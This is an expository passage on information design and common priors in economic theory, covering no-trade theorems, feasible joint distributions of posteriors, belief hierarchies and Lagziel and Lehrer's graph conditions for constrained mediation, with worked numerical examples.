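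In one of their examples, a manager wants at least one of two workers to stay optimistic if a project is bad. Suppose good and bad projects are equally likely. If the project is good, the manager tells both workers "good". If it is bad, he tells one of them, chosen at random, "good" and the other "bad". A worker who hears "good" believes the project is good with probability 2/3, so even in the bad state one worker always holds this belief. No other plan gives the more optimistic worker a higher average belief in the bad state. In that state, each worker's odds that the project is good average at most 1, so the larger of the two odds averages at most 2, and the corresponding belief averages at most 2/3.

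### When beliefs about the other agents are given

Suppose next that we know what each agent would believe about the state and the other agents' signals after each signal she might receive, but we don't know how often the signals occur. We want to know whether a common prior could have produced these beliefs.

For example, Ann and Bob each see a signal, either 1 or 2. Whichever signal she sees, Ann thinks that Bob's matches hers with probability 2/3. Bob always thinks that the signals match with probability 1/2. Both consider the signals unrelated to the state, which they think is high with probability 1/2. No common prior fits these beliefs, since the average probability of a match can't be both 2/3 and 1/2. They can therefore agree on a bet in which Bob pays Ann 5 if the signals match and she pays him 7 if they differ, since each expects to gain 1.

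For finitely many agents, signals and states, the no-trade theorem and its converse from Morris's 1991 thesis together show that a common prior giving every signal positive probability exists if and only if no bet has all three of these properties: it never costs an outsider money, every agent will accept it whatever her signal, and some agent expects to gain from it after at least one signal. The payments can depend on the state and on everyone's signals. Morris recalls attaching little importance to the converse. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994) concentrates on risk-averse traders and includes the converse as part of a lemma in the appendix.

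Feinberg (2000) wanted a test that uses only the agents' present beliefs, because the stage before anyone received information may never have existed. In Samet's geometric proof (1998), each of Ann's possible beliefs is a point in the space of probability distributions over states and signals. Any prior that would give her these beliefs is an average of the points, weighted by the probabilities of her signals. A common prior exists exactly when all the agents' sets of such averages share a point. If two agents' sets do not meet, a plane separates them, and its coefficients give the payments in a bet.

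Whether a joint distribution of posteriors is feasible is a different question from whether the agents' full beliefs have a common prior. In the example, both posteriors for the state are always 1/2. This joint distribution is feasible because it arises when neither agent learns anything, but the agents' full beliefs have no common prior. An analyst testing feasibility knows how often each combination of posteriors occurs and can choose the agents' beliefs about each other. When she looks for a common prior, those beliefs are fixed, but she can choose the frequencies of the signals.

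In the feasibility problem, agents bet only on the state, because the analyst does not know what they believe about anything else. Morris gets from the no-trade theorem to feasibility by adding an outsider with no private information, whose beliefs must equal the common prior, and restricting the agents to bets on the state. P specifies the outsider's beliefs about the posteriors but not about the state, so the proof has a second step to find suitable beliefs about the state.

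Agents can lack a common prior even when no two of them disagree about anything they both consider possible. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) traces such cases to "holes" in the pattern of overlaps between the agents. Suppose there are three outcomes, and Ann considers only 1 and 2 possible, Bob only 2 and 3, and Carol only 3 and 1. Each thinks the first outcome listed is twice as likely as the second. Any two of them share just one outcome, so they have nothing to disagree about. But a common prior would have to make outcome 1 twice as likely as 2, 2 twice as likely as 3, and 3 twice as likely as 1, which is impossible.

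### Belief hierarchies

An agent's *belief hierarchy* consists of her belief about the state, her belief about the other agents' beliefs about the state, and so on. Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva (2020) studied which joint distributions of hierarchies are possible. As Herings and colleagues explain, their condition uses the belief about the state that someone would have if she knew every agent's hierarchy. This belief must average to the prior. Together with the frequencies of the hierarchies, it must also reproduce what each agent believes.

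Specifying the hierarchies removes much of the freedom in the feasibility problem. In an earlier example with 60 companies and posteriors of 1/2 and 1/4, the number d of defaults among the 10 companies for which both posteriors were 1/2 could be anything from 0 to 10. But an agent with posterior 1/2 gives probability d/20 to the event that the company will default and the other agent's posterior is also 1/2, so her hierarchy determines d.

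Corrao and Morris give an explicit no-trade condition for distributions of hierarchies, where the bets can now depend on the other agents' hierarchies as well as the state. Their framework also covers less detailed descriptions of the agents, such as their beliefs about the state alone, their expectations of a numerical state, or the actions they choose in a game.

### Which combinations of beliefs can occur

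Herings and colleagues also ask what is possible if we know only some combinations of posteriors and not their probabilities. With finitely many states, each with positive prior probability, a given combination can occur with positive probability if and only if there is a state that every agent considers possible.

If there is no state that every agent considers possible, the combination can't occur, because in every state at least one agent would give the true state probability zero. If there is such a state, we can produce the combination by sending each agent one of two messages, independently given the state. In state k, agent i receives the first message with probability proportional to x_i(k)/p(k), scaled so that the largest of these probabilities across states is 1. By Bayes' rule, this message gives her the posterior x_i. In a state that every agent considers possible, there is a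 positive probability that they all receive their first message.

With two equally likely states, for example, Ann can be certain of the high state while Bob gives it a probability of 0.01. Under this construction, this happens with probability 1/198, or about 0.5 per cent. With three states, a combination of beliefs can be impossible even if every pair of agents has a state that both consider possible. If Ann rules out A, Bob rules out B and Carol rules out C, each pair still has such a state, but no state is possible for all three.

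Any finite collection of individually possible combinations of posteriors can occur under one information structure, if other combinations can occur too. Requiring that no others occur is more demanding. Herings and colleagues give an example with three agents, two states, a prior of 1/6 on the high state, and four combinations. In three of them, two agents have a posterior of 1/2 and the third is certain that the state is low. In the fourth, all three are certain that it is low. Each combination is possible, but these four can't be the only ones, because in each of them at least one agent is certain that the state is low, so the high state could never occur.

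Letting all three agents also have a posterior of 1/2 at the same time solves the problem. Suppose 20 of 120 companies default, and all three lenders have a posterior of 1/2 for those 20. For each pair of lenders, there are a different 10 of the other companies for which those two are at 1/2 and the third is at 0. All three are at 0 for the remaining 70. Each lender is then at 1/2 for 40 companies, of which 20 default.

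### Posteriors on a graph

In *Constrained Mediation*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2025) study agents who already have private information and then hear a public announcement from an adviser, who may not know the state exactly. The prior, the agents' information and the adviser's information are fixed. Lagziel and Lehrer ask whether the adviser can give the agents a specified set of posteriors after one particular announcement.

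The answer uses a graph whose points are the states, with a link between two states if some agent can't tell them apart. For a link from state j to state k, let φ(j, k) be the ratio of their desired posterior probabilities divided by the ratio of their prior probabilities. If f(k) is the probability of the announcement in state k, Bayes' rule gives

φ(j, k) = f(j)/f(k).

The adviser must give f the same value in states that he can't tell apart. This leads to two conditions:

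- *Internal consistency* concerns paths along the links that end at their starting state or at a state the adviser can't distinguish from it. The values of φ along such a path must multiply to 1.
- *External consistency* concerns routes that also jump between separate pieces of the graph, from one state to another that the adviser can't distinguish from it. If the last jump leads back to the start, the values of φ along the links must again multiply to 1.

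Lagziel and Lehrer prove that, if every state remains possible after the announcement, the adviser can produce the desired posteriors if and only if both conditions hold. The conditions are necessary because the values of f cancel along any such route. They are sufficient because we can choose f at one state and use the links and jumps to calculate it elsewhere, with the same result by every route.

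The main example has five equally likely states. Ann can't tell 1 from 2, or 4 from 5. Bob can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. The adviser can't tell 1 from 4, or 2, 3 and 5 apart. After the announcement, Ann should give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 to states 1 and 2 if one of them has occurred, and the same to 4 and 5. Bob should give 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 to states 1, 2 and 3.

The graph has one piece with states 1, 2 and 3, all linked to each other, and another with states 4 and 5. The ratios are φ(1, 2) = 1/2, φ(2, 3) = 1, φ(3, 1) = 2 and φ(4, 5) = 1/2.

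1. The path 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 gives 1/2 × 1 × 2 = 1.
2. The adviser can't tell 2 from 3, and φ(2, 3) is 1, as internal consistency requires.
3. A route between the pieces goes from 1 to 2, jumps to 5, goes to 4 and jumps back to 1. It gives φ(1, 2) · φ(5, 4) = 1/2 × 2 = 1.

The adviser can therefore produce these posteriors, for instance by making the announcement with probability 1/5 in states 1 and 4 and with probability 2/5 in states 2, 3 and 5. If Ann instead had to assign probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5 to states 4 and 5, the product along the third route would be 1/2 × 4 = 2, and no announcement would work.

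If the adviser knows the state exactly, only closed paths along the links matter. In 2009, José Rodrigues-Neto used the same kind of test to determine whether agents' beliefs have a common prior. In the earlier example with matching signals, the four combinations of signals form a closed path whose ratios multiply to 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4, so no common prior exists.

The adviser's limited knowledge also means that averaging two sets of posteriors he can produce may give one he can't. In one example, there is one agent and four states with prior probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and the adviser can't tell 1 from 3, or 2 from 4. If an announcement is twice as likely in states 2 and 4 as in 1 and 3, the agent's posteriors are (1/3, 2/3) on the first pair of states she can't tell apart and (1/5, 4/5) on the second. If it is half as likely in 2 and 4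 as in 1 and 3, they are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2). The averages are (1/2, 1/2) and (7/20, 13/20). But her posterior on the first pair is (1/2, 1/2) only if the announcement is equally likely in all four states, and then her posterior on the second pair is (1/3, 2/3).
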